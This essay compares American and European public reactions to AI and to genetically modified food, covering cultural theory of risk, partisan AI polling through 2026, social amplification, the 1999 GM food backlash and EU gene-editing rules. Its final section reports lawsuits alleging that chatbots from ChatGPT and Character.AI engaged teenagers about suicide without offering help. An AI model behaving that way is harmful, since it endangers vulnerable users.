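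A factor that explains a small percentage of the variation in worry can still make a difference that matters in politics. Suppose worldviews explain 5% of the variation in worry about some risk, and both follow a bell curve. Then about 57% of people in the more worry-prone half of the worldview scale will be more worried than the typical person, compared with 43% in the other half. That 14-point gap is as large as the one between Republicans and Democrats over AI in 2021.

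Sjöberg's use of averages is also a problem, because cultural theorists needn't expect worldviews to matter equally for every risk. In his data, egalitarian views correlated at 0.59 with concern about racial injustice but only 0.29 with concern about nuclear energy. Sjöberg takes this as a sign that the scales measure politics and have little to do with technology. That seems right for most technologies, but it leaves open what happens when a technology becomes a political issue.

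Kahan points out that most risks never divide the public. Americans don't split into cultural camps over medical X-rays, for instance. Division starts when a position on a risk comes to signal membership in one group and insult another. Cultural theory gives a reasonable guess about who will take which side if that happens, but it is much less useful for predicting whether it will happen. Forecasters of opinion about AI need to know both.

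The measures also work less well outside the United States. Borozdina and colleagues gave the same twelve statements to 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. In Seoul, answers to the statements about hierarchy were not consistent with one another, and worldviews predicted environmental concern less well than in Arkansas. Kahan suspects that his own scales, developed with American participants, would also do poorly abroad.

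### When conservatives were warier of AI

In 2021 researchers found nearly the reverse of the party divide over AI that cultural theory would predict in the United States. Applied straightforwardly, the theory predicts that egalitarians will worry most about AI, because large companies build it and limiting it would mean regulating them. American egalitarians lean towards the Democrats and individualists towards the Republicans, so Democrats should have been the more worried party.

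Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, ran five online studies. In the first, 400 people read about AI's promise and dangers, then rated how comfortable they would be relying on it. More conservative people were less comfortable with AI that drives cars or diagnoses diseases, and they saw more risk in it. Conservatism alone explained 1% to 4% of the differences in comfort.

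In the second study, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from evaluating jokes to diagnosing disease. Conservatives trusted it slightly less than liberals did with tasks that had serious consequences, and no less with the others. The third study randomly assigned 502 people to judge either AI that drives a car or AI that recommends music. Conservatives saw more risk than liberals did in the AI that drives a car, and about the same risk in the AI that recommends music.

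Castelo and Ward then tried to change conservatives' minds. Earlier research on health insurance had suggested that conservatives respond better to arguments about purity, such as reducing the number of diseased people, than to arguments about fairness. For AI in healthcare, the purity argument made no clear difference to conservatives, and liberals liked it less than the fairness argument. A final study of 188 conservatives added arguments about patriotism and tradition and found no effect.

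Castelo and Ward think conservatives are more averse to AI because they are more sensitive to threat. As they acknowledge, they measured people's conservatism but did not change it, so they could not show that it caused the aversion. If sensitivity to threat were the main cause, one would expect conservatives to stay warier as long as AI seemed risky.

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) measured worldviews directly. In May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults, recruited online to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. The survey measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions based on Kahan's. It also measured general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", a distrust of new technology and the people who make it.

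They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions at once and links them in a chain. Background and values affect how much benefit people expect from AI, and expected benefit affects whether they support its use. Values can also affect support directly:

total effect on support = direct effect + (effect on expected benefit × effect of benefit on support)

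In the data, about half of the total effect of people's background and values on support for using AI came through expected benefit. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that one extra unit of individualism adds 0.3 to expected benefit, and one extra unit of expected benefit adds 0.5 to support. The indirect effect is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the direct effect is also 0.15, the total is 0.30, and half of it comes through expected benefit.

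To see how much values mattered, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues refitted the model with every path from values to the outcomes set to zero.

| Outcome | Variation explained, full model | Without paths from values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| Support for using AI | 47% | 46% |
| Support for careful management of AI | 24% | 9% |
| Support for government regulation of AI | 20% | 8% |

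Removing values from the model barely reduced how well it predicted support for using AI, because expected benefit was still included and provides most of the predictive power for that outcome. For the other four outcomes, values accounted for half or more of what the model could explain.

These percentages are only a partial answer to Sjöberg. The techno-skepticism scale includes the statement "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", and people who agree with that are, unsurprisingly, cool towards AI. The model also can't establish cause and effect. The researchers chose the direction of each arrow, and they point out that a model with different arrows could fit the data equally well.

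Egalitarians tend to be suspicious of many other technologies, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that they, like individualists, tended to support AI. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Conservatives were less supportive than liberals of using AI and of having the government regulate it, but more supportive of using it to predict crime or in weapons. People seem to have been judging the institutions that would use AI as well as the technology.

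Few people in the 2021 sample held strong opinions about AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues expected attitudes to change as AI's effects became more visible, and attitudes have since changed.

### The parties change places

Pew Research Center (2026) reported in September that Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans for the first time since Pew began asking. The table shows what share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

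| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Republican lead in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | +14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | +14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | +13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | −1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | −7 |

Concern about AI rose sharply among both Democrats and Republicans between 2022 and 2023, and the parties diverged only afterwards. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while hardly changing among moderates in both parties.

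The parties also switched places on jobs, though only Democrats' expectations changed much. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did.

Polls from autumn 2026 show larger gaps on most questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers the October Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September.

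| Question | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (June) | Pew Research Center | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI's risks are very serious (September) | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | Los Angeles Times | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| AI is bad for society (October) | The Pulse of NH | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction (October) | The Pulse of NH | 40% | 24% | 16 |
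| High risk of more economic inequality (October) | The Pulse of NH | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI (October) | The Pulse of NH | 68% | 55% | 13 |

Views on AI are still far from a reliable sign of which party someone supports. About half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Most people in both parties want the government to keep it under human control and protect workers, and majorities in both see a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. Voters also disagree about which party would handle AI better. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that Republicans had a small lead on that question in a *New York Times*/Siena poll, while the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

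### Values, leaders or the party in power

People's values may shape their views of AI more than they did in 2021, when AI was an abstract idea to most Americans. By 2026 it meant some of the country's largest companies, their data centres and a fight over regulation, subjects on which egalitarians and individualists usually disagree. This would explain why people at the ideological ends changed their views and moderates did not, and why inequality divides the parties more than any other question in the table. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm, and Republicans economic growth and competition with China, much as Douglas and Wildavsky would have expected.

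Participants in the nanotechnology experiment had no cultural divide until they received information, whereas Americans in 2021 were already divided over AI, in the opposite direction from the divide that emerged in the experiment. Explaining this reversal by values requires assuming that AI came to mean something different, and nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

Another possibility is that people take cues from political leaders. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, mainly because he fears that China would gain an advantage. He called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, too late to have caused the reversal, since Pew had finished its fieldwork in June. But his earlier support for the industry could have contributed, and Democrats may have grown more suspicious of AI partly because he favoured it.

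The rise from a 7-point gap in June to 24 points in YouGov's poll a few days after the "hoax" remark is not good evidence that the remark widened the gap. YouGov asked about something else, offered different answer choices and drew on a panel of volunteers. Measuring the remark's effect would require asking similar samples the same question just before and just after he made it.

Which party holds power may affect concern about AI, whatever its leaders say about the technology. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, which gives them less reason to fear a technology the government is supposed to oversee. The timing of changes in concern fits this explanation fairly well. Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Trump, and concern rose by five points among Democrats and fell by five among Republicans. But Republicans' lead in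 concern had already shrunk from 13 points to 9 under Biden, although a change that small could be partly noise. Concern among Democrats also rose another five points in Trump's second year, although the president had not changed.

These explanations are compatible, and the reversal probably owes something to all of them. They do lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | If Trump takes AI's dangers more seriously | If a Democrat becomes president in 2029 | As people learn more about AI |
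|---|---|---|---|
| Values | little change | Democrats stay more worried | the gap widens |
| Leaders' cues | Republicans become more worried | depends on what the new president says | people who follow politics closely move first |
| Party in power | little change | Republicans become more worried again | no clear effect |

A test of whether Trump's words change Republicans' views of AI risk may already have begun. In early November 2026, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Because these signals are mixed, even a strong response to his words would be hard to detect. A clearer test would be an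 experiment that shows randomly chosen Republicans either a warning about AI from Trump or the same warning from an unnamed speaker.

Some worry about AI may have little to do with politics. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans from an earlier Pew survey into four groups by their views of AI, and placed 29% in the most alarmed group. People who worried more about AI also tended to see bigger problems with driving in their communities, such as speeding and drunk drivers. The researchers take this as support for cultural theory. The pattern fits Sjöberg's finding at least as well, since drunk driving is not an especially egalitarian concern, and some people worry more than others about most things.

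## How genetically modified food became a controversy

Worldviews help predict which side people take in a dispute over a risk, but most risks never lead to a dispute. GM food led to one in Europe within about three years, without any public health disaster. Americans argued about it far less, although they ate far more of it.

### Social amplification

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm and expense. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size, so they rate the certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives as equally bad. Kasperson and colleagues argued that much of the damage can come later, from what people tell one another about a hazard and how they respond. Social amplification is the process by which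 media, groups and institutions enlarge or shrink that response.

The process begins with a risk event, such as an accident or the discovery of pollution. News of it passes through "stations", which include scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners, friends and neighbours. Each station selects part of the message, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a changed version. Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that can enlarge the response: volume, dispute over the facts, dramatic presentation, and words or images with strong associations. They think volume can have this effect whether or not the reports are accurate.

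People then judge what the event means for the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A small accident in a genetic engineering laboratory may cause much wider concern than a train crash that kills many people, because people think they understand trains but take the laboratory accident as evidence that nobody fully understands or controls the technology.

The consequences spread widely and include lost sales, protests, new rules, distrust of institutions and resistance to other technologies. The accident at Three Mile Island probably killed nobody through radiation, but it devastated the company that owned the reactor and led to tighter regulation of the whole industry. Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including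 theirs, fell by more than a quarter.

Kasperson and colleagues also describe the opposite process, attenuation, in which the public pays little attention to a serious hazard. Their examples include smoking and radon gas in homes.

Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. But the word "amplification" suggests an original signal of the correct size, and people disagree about what that size was for GM food. Someone who thinks GM food is safe will see the protests of 1999 as amplification, while an opponent could see the earlier calm as attenuation. The social amplification framework is more useful for deciding where to look than for judging who was right, and they admit that it is not a predictive theory. An early test, *Social amplification of risk*, used a database of 128 hazard events and concluded that social processes substantially shape a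 hazard's impact, but that the amount of amplification depends systematically on the kind of risk.

### A confident industry

Genetic engineering began in the early 1970s, and scientists in the field worried about safety from the start. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors met at Asilomar in California and drew up voluntary guidelines for the research. A year later Herbert Boyer, one of its pioneers, co-founded Genentech, whose bacteria were soon producing human insulin for diabetics.

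Agricultural firms expected similar success. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that they saw their work as humanitarian, innovative and good for the environment, so the later backlash largely surprised them. They had some reason for confidence, since 73% of Americans supported genetic engineering in 1995, although activists such as Jeremy Rifkin had criticised it since the 1970s.

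The first GM food on general sale was the Flavr Savr tomato, which the American company Calgene introduced in May 1994. Calgene's scientists had added a gene that slowed the breakdown of pectin, the substance that keeps a tomato firm. The company labelled the packaging, handed out brochures explaining the engineering, and printed a telephone number for questions. Demand held up, but Calgene knew little about shipping fruit. Its staff packed lorries so badly that they had to remove some of the tomatoes with shovels, and the product never made a profit.

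Britain's first GM products were also well received. In the early 1990s, shops sold "vegetarian" cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast, and two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995–96. Durant and Lindsey (2000), in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a report for the British Parliament's science office, found that neither product had drawn sustained criticism in the press. The paste carried a label, so anyone who disliked the idea could buy a different paste.

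### Beef and soya

In March 1996, the British health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that scientists had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. Its most likely source was beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". The government had spent years telling people that beef was safe, and the announcement badly damaged confidence in the officials responsible for food safety.

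BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, so its effect on the reception of GM food is an example of a ripple from one technology to another. Durant and Lindsey measured part of this effect in newspapers, finding that a quarter of British articles on GM food in January 1999 also mentioned BSE or a related term.

In the autumn of 1996, shipments of North American soya began to arrive in Europe with GM and conventional beans mixed together. Until then, consumers had been able to choose whether to buy a few labelled GM foods. Because food manufacturers use soya in many processed products, most people would soon be eating unlabelled GM ingredients whether they wanted to or not. The worldwide area planted with GM crops also grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999.

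The soya may have mattered as much as BSE, which British accounts of the controversy tend to put first. In a European survey from the autumn of 1996, after Dorrell's announcement, 33% of people in Britain opposed GM food. Britain was the centre of the BSE epidemic but ranked only tenth of 16 countries for opposition, far behind Austria at 69% and Sweden at 58%.

Some researchers noticed the problem early. In 1997 a group at Lancaster University published *Uncertain World*, a study of British attitudes to GM food. The STEPS Centre reports that Robert May, the government's chief scientist, called it "a remarkably prescient document" in March 1999 and said he wished he had read it earlier.

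### The Pusztai affair and "Frankenstein food"

Arpad Pusztai, a biologist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, was an expert on lectins, toxic proteins that plants produce to repel insects. His team had fed rats potatoes genetically modified to carry a lectin gene from the snowdrop. In August 1998 he said on the television programme *World in Action* that the potatoes had harmed the rats' immune systems, although he had not yet published the results. *Advocacy Science* reports that the institute's director telephoned to congratulate him on his modest manner. The institute then suspended Pusztai for going public before other scientists had reviewed the work.

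Opposition was already growing. That April the frozen food retailer Iceland had removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and in June the Prince of Wales had called for a public debate. In July English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, had asked for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting.

In January 1999 a House of Lords committee concluded that the benefits of GM food greatly outweighed the risks, while about 100 chefs and food writers began a campaign to ban it. Early in February the leader of the opposition called for a moratorium, and the two main parties no longer agreed on biotechnology. The *Daily Mail* and the *Independent on Sunday* launched campaigns. An environmental organisation arranged a letter from some 20 scientists in support of Pusztai, which the *Guardian* published on 12 February. GM food then led the national news for eight to ten days,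 and Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's house.

Durant and Lindsey collected articles from 11 newspapers between January and June and recorded who had written the news stories.

| Type of journalist | Before 31 January | 1–10 February | 11–12 February | 13–20 February | 20 February–8 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 41% | 40% | 45% | 38% | 32% |
| Environmental | 18% | 13% | 9% | 17% | 19% |
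| General news | 0% | 7% | 18% | 21% | 15% |
| Consumer | 5% | 7% | 0% | 14% | 12% |
| Science and technology | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |

Science reporters wrote none of the news stories in the two days when the controversy broke. Other reporters treated GM food mainly as an issue of politics, the environment and consumer rights, which helps explain why so many scientists thought the coverage was unscientific.

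Some of the press coverage was lurid. On 16 February the *Mirror* reported the prime minister's support for GM food under the headline "The Prime Monster", while the *Daily Telegraph* ran "Blair gives his blessing to GM foods". Durant and Lindsey found that alarming headlines came from newspapers that were campaigning on the issue, including the *Guardian*, so the division was not between tabloids and serious newspapers. The *Daily Mail* and the *Express* were competing for the same readers, and each tried to outdo the other.

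The phrase "Frankenstein food", later shortened to "Frankenfood", combines two of the four frames. Frankenstein's creature is an offence against nature, and its maker can't control it. Speakers at the National Academies workshop thought labels like this work quickly because they fit ideas people already have.

Hawkes, who was science editor of *The Times*, blamed inaccurate reporting and a "media feeding frenzy" of the kind that suddenly stops. The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well, because Iceland had acted ten months before the storm and coverage afterwards stayed well above its 1998 level. Durant and Lindsey argue that newspapers and readers reinforced each other, and that editors campaigned because government policy had moved away from public opinion. The *Sunday Times* had once campaigned alone, without success, against the accepted scientific view of AIDS. On Durant and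 Lindsey's account, the letter was only a trigger, and another event could have had the same effect. This seems broadly right, although it can't be tested.

### Supermarkets and the moratorium

Iceland's decision led to similar announcements, until nearly every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in western Europe had given up GM ingredients. Mohorčich explains this through the supply chain, in which farmers sell to grain traders, traders to manufacturers, and manufacturers to shops. Each depends on its buyers, so pressure on the shops travels back up the chain. Campaigners therefore needed to persuade only a few dozen retailers, rather than millions of shoppers or thousands of farmers.

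A retailer may have good reason to drop an ingredient that most of its customers accept. Suppose a supermarket chain makes £100 million a year in profit, and GM soya would save it £500,000 a year. If one shopper in a hundred went to a rival because of the soya, the chain would lose about £1 million a year in profit, twice what it saved.

Sainsbury's, one of the chains that had sold the labelled tomato paste, said in 1999 that it would stop selling GM food. Nettleton (1999), a food scientist, pointed out that the paste had sold well and concluded that campaigners who demanded labels really wanted a ban. That may be true of some campaigners. The episode also shows that a retailer's decisions don't always reflect what its customers buy.

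Governments soon followed, and from 1998 or 1999, depending on the account, the EU stopped approving new GM products. No law required this moratorium, but enough member states refused to go ahead with approvals. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* quotes the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, as saying of Europeans that "it does not matter what research shows". At the time, five of the 15 member states opposed rules that would have allowed approvals to resume. The moratorium formally ended in 2004, but very little changed on farms. The only GM crop that farmers in the EU can legally grow is an insect-resistant maize, which is grown mostly in Spain.

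Opposition had grown in most of Europe by then, though very unevenly. Mohorčich gives figures from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey.

| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | +30 |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | +26 |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | +25 |
| France | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | +7 |
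| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | +3 |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | +1 |

Opposition in Britain rose by about 20 points, less than in Greece, Luxembourg or Belgium. The controversy in the British press therefore can't be the main reason for the change across Europe.

### Why the United States took another course

American opinion moved much less. The share of consumers who said they would be less likely to buy food modified to resist insects rose from 23% in 1997 to 27% in 1999.

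Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999), in *Worlds apart*, compared European and American surveys from 1996–97 with press coverage and policy from 1984 to 1996. As Mohorčich summarises their findings, coverage of GM food grew more in Europe than in the United States between 1993 and 1996, and European attitudes then became more negative. The European press was not reliably more hostile than the American press. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that in disputes over technology, more coverage makes people more negative, whatever its tone. This matches what Kasperson and colleagues had proposed about volume. But editors also print more about subjects that already worry their readers, so public concern may have caused some of the coverage.

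Trust is another likely cause. American regulators had suffered no scandal like BSE. According to Just Food, Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel argue in a paper that BSE opened a "political window" for opponents of new food technology in Europe.

Lynch and Vogel also point to economic interests. In 1996–97 the EU had 485 biotechnology companies with 39,000 employees, while the United States had about 1,300 with 153,000 employees and six times the revenue. American farmers soon had a stake too. *More than a Food Fight*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by 2001 they were sowing GM seed for over half of the country's soybeans and over 70% of its cotton. European politicians could refuse GM crops without taking anything away from their own farmers, and most of the companies affected were foreign.

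The EU also wrote special rules for genetically engineered plants, whereas American agencies mostly applied existing law to the finished product. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes this difference to recent changes in the politics of risk regulation in Europe, so the rules may have been as much a result of European distrust as a cause of it. The rules also created a special approval procedure, which allowed governments to block approvals.

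With only two cases and at least four explanations, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The evidence suggests that distrust made Europeans receptive and the lack of a strong domestic interest left politicians free to respond.

Opposition also limited which GM crops Americans grew. Farmers decided crop by crop, and mostly adopted those used for animal feed and processed ingredients. Restaurant and catering chains told potato growers they were worried about campaigns against GM chips, and the GM potato disappeared from the market. In 2004 Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, dropped its GM wheat. RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004) explains that many American and Canadian farmers opposed the wheat because they feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

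### What the objectors meant

Opinion surveys show how many people object, but little about why. Between 1998 and 2000 the PABE project for the European Commission held 55 focus groups, 11 each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002) report in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* that the researchers chose participants they expected to disagree. To their surprise, much the same arguments came up in every group in all five countries. The arguments also hardly changed between September 1998 and October 1999, although the public dispute grew much fiercer in Britain and France.

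Marris and colleagues list 12 key questions participants asked. Two were about benefit, asking why anyone needed GM crops and who would gain from them. Three were about consent, including who had decided to develop the crops and why nobody had told the public before they reached the shops. The other seven were about competence and accountability, such as whether regulators could stand up to large companies, what plans existed if something went wrong, and who would then be responsible. Most of the 12 belong to the control frame. Participants tended to call GM crops unnatural, but they did not think ordinary modern farming was natural either.

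Most participants were ambivalent about GM food. They did not demand zero risk and assumed that scientists could not foresee everything, but they distrusted officials who denied being uncertain. They also disliked the claim that GM crops would feed the world, which they saw as a marketing ploy.

Participants knew little about genetics, but they drew on other knowledge, such as that bees fly from field to field and that people don't always follow rules. Above all, they remembered how institutions had behaved. They saw BSE as a typical failure, while many officials thought it was an exceptional one that had destroyed public trust. Participants expected regulators to handle GM food in the same way.

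The stable arguments in the PABE results are compatible with the sharp rise in opposition in the Eurobarometer figures. The dispute may have led more people to act on doubts they already had, or to give pollsters a firm answer, without giving them new doubts. Focus groups can't test this because they show the range of arguments, not how many people hold each one.

### Did ignorance drive the opposition?

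Many scientists and politicians thought that people opposed GM food because they did not understand it, an idea communication researchers call the deficit model. In April 1999 the cabinet minister Jack Cunningham accused the media of "mass hysteria". In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) describe the policy that follows from the deficit model, which is that trusted sources should accurately explain to the public that scientists had found no unique risks in GM crops.

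A good many objectors to GM food probably hold a mistaken belief about its safety. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* notes that major scientific bodies consider food from GM crops as safe as any other, while public opinion in many countries is sceptical. In a 2016 Chinese survey, nearly 14% thought that GM technology was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China. False reports also circulated in 1999, including the *Guardian*'s claim that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, controlled the rights to the gene that Pusztai had used in his potatoes.

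But *Biotechnology and the European public*, by Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, found widespread opposition to GM food in the 1999 Eurobarometer alongside support for medical uses of biotechnology. People who misunderstand genetics should be wary of both. Medicines offered an obvious benefit, while GM food offered shoppers very little. Mohorčich adds that the evidence linking education to attitudes is mixed, and that greater public awareness of GM food went with more negative views. The nanotechnology experiment also suggests that information can divide people as easily as reassure them.

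The PABE questions are the strongest evidence against the deficit model, because a course in genetics would not answer most of them. Someone who accepted that GM soya was safe could still ask who had decided to put it in their food. British social scientists made a similar point in October 1999, saying that the government had underestimated the public's intelligence and that science could not answer all the questions (Reuters, 1999).

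The PABE evidence also has a weakness, because the reasons people give in a discussion group are not always the causes of their opinions. A participant who found GM food disgusting might have preferred to talk about accountability. Even so, ignorance does not explain the opposition as a whole, though it probably explains some of the fear about health and helps to explain how one unpublished experiment could have such an effect.

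### Gene-edited plants in the EU in late 2026

Breeders can now change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, or insert a gene from a plant it could naturally cross with. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with new mutagenesis techniques fell under the 2001 GMO law. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the European Parliament adopted them on 17 June 2026. The vote was 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

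The EU's regulation on plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs) came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old GMO rules. The new rules divide NGT plants into two categories, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | limited, and possible through conventional breeding | more extensive or complex |
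| Before sale | officials verify the category, then treat the plant as conventional | risk assessment and authorisation under GMO law |
| Label on food | not required | required |
| Label on seed | required | required |
| Organic farming | not allowed | not allowed |

Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1. Member states may still ban the cultivation of NGT-2 plants. Older kinds of GM crops, which carry genes from unrelated species, remain under the 2001 law.

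European opinion of GM food had softened before the vote, but *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* cites surveys in which 60% of Europeans were still reluctant about it in 2019, down from 86% in 1999. Critics of the new law raise familiar objections. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) quotes the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe, which complains of "invisible and undetectable" plants. Other critics fear that patents will strengthen the large seed companies.

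Food from NGT-1 plants will not be labelled as such for shoppers. Supermarkets could still refuse it by requiring their suppliers to avoid NGT-1 plants, which suppliers could identify because the EU will list every NGT-1 variety in a public database and seed bags must carry a label.

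## Health: harm to bodies, minds and children

The controversy over GM food in the British press grew out of a claim that modified potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. That claim belongs to the health frame, which covers physical harm such as poisoning, injury and death, and mental harm such as delusions, despair and unhealthy attachment. People also worry about loss of ability, for example that pupils who get a machine to do their homework will never learn to do it themselves.

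Fears about AI are mostly about harm to the mind, whereas fears about GM food were nearly all about physical harm. Even the AI-related deaths in the news resulted from conversations with AI, if the families are right.

### Why health stories spread

Adam Raine, an American teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after allegedly discussing his plans at length with ChatGPT. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use two findings from psychology to explain why his story spread so widely. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and they remember information better when they can connect it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine losing a child, and most adults remember feeling alone as teenagers, but few people have any experience that resembles human extinction.

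According to the paper, online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered AI-linked suicides, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Search data doesn't measure what people concluded from the stories, and the paper argues for a campaign strategy that its evidence supports. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to push for responsible AI. Still, it is plausible that the coverage prompted the searches. Named victims have relatives whom journalists can interview and who can sue, and the campaign against GM food never had a named victim.

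### Eating something unsafe

Opponents of GM food could raise fears about everyday meals even when they had no victim to cite, because people eat several times a day, feed their children, and can't see or taste a changed gene.

Allergy was the most concrete fear, and it had some basis. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Tests on blood from people with nut allergies showed that the beans contained a Brazil nut allergen, and the company abandoned them. Campaigners could cite the case as a near miss and the industry as proof that testing worked.

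In 2000, campaigners found traces of StarLink, a genetically modified maize, in American taco shells. Regulators had approved it only for animal feed because they could not rule out allergic reactions. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products, and dozens of people reported feeling ill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found no antibodies to the maize protein in the blood of those it tested.

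Fears about long-term effects were harder to answer, since a test lasting a few months can't rule out a harm that takes 30 years to appear. In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no difference that pointed to GM food as a cause of disease. Still, when Pew surveyed 20 places in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% of people thought GM food was unsafe to eat and 13% thought it was safe.

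Europeans have worn unlabelled clothes made from GM cotton for decades, and hardly anyone has objected. This is rough evidence that people object to GM food partly because they eat it.

### Insulin from engineered bacteria

Engineered insulin caused less public alarm than engineered soya, even though people with type 1 diabetes inject insulin every day of their lives. This suggests that putting an engineered product into the body is not enough to cause alarm. Drug companies used to extract insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria carrying a human gene, and it soon replaced most animal insulin with little public resistance.

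The usual explanation is that patients could see the benefit. Someone with type 1 diabetes dies without insulin, so a small unknown risk is easy to accept, and the patient who takes it also gets the benefit. A shopper can eat ordinary soya instead of GM soya, so even a tiny risk looks pointless.

This explanation needs some care, because animal insulin already kept patients alive. Genetic engineering mainly offered a more reliable supply and a closer match to the body's own hormone. People could see the benefit of insulin, but engineering was only a way of making it, as it was only a way of growing soya. The medical setting probably helped too, since a doctor prescribed the drug and a regulator had examined trials of it in patients.

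Genetically engineered insulin did meet some resistance. In the late 1980s some British patients who had switched from animal insulin said that they no longer noticed the warning signs of low blood sugar. Later reviews of clinical trials found little difference between the two kinds. In Frankfurt, residents and Green politicians opposed a factory where the chemical company Hoechst planned to make insulin with bacteria. A court stopped the project in 1989, and production did not begin until 1998. In the meantime, German patients injected imported insulin made in much the same way. The factory's neighbours were in roughly the same position as the soya shopper, because they would have borne its risks without needing its product.

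### Deaths linked to chatbots

Character.AI is an American company whose app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, used the app before he died by suicide in 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that Setzer felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the company neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

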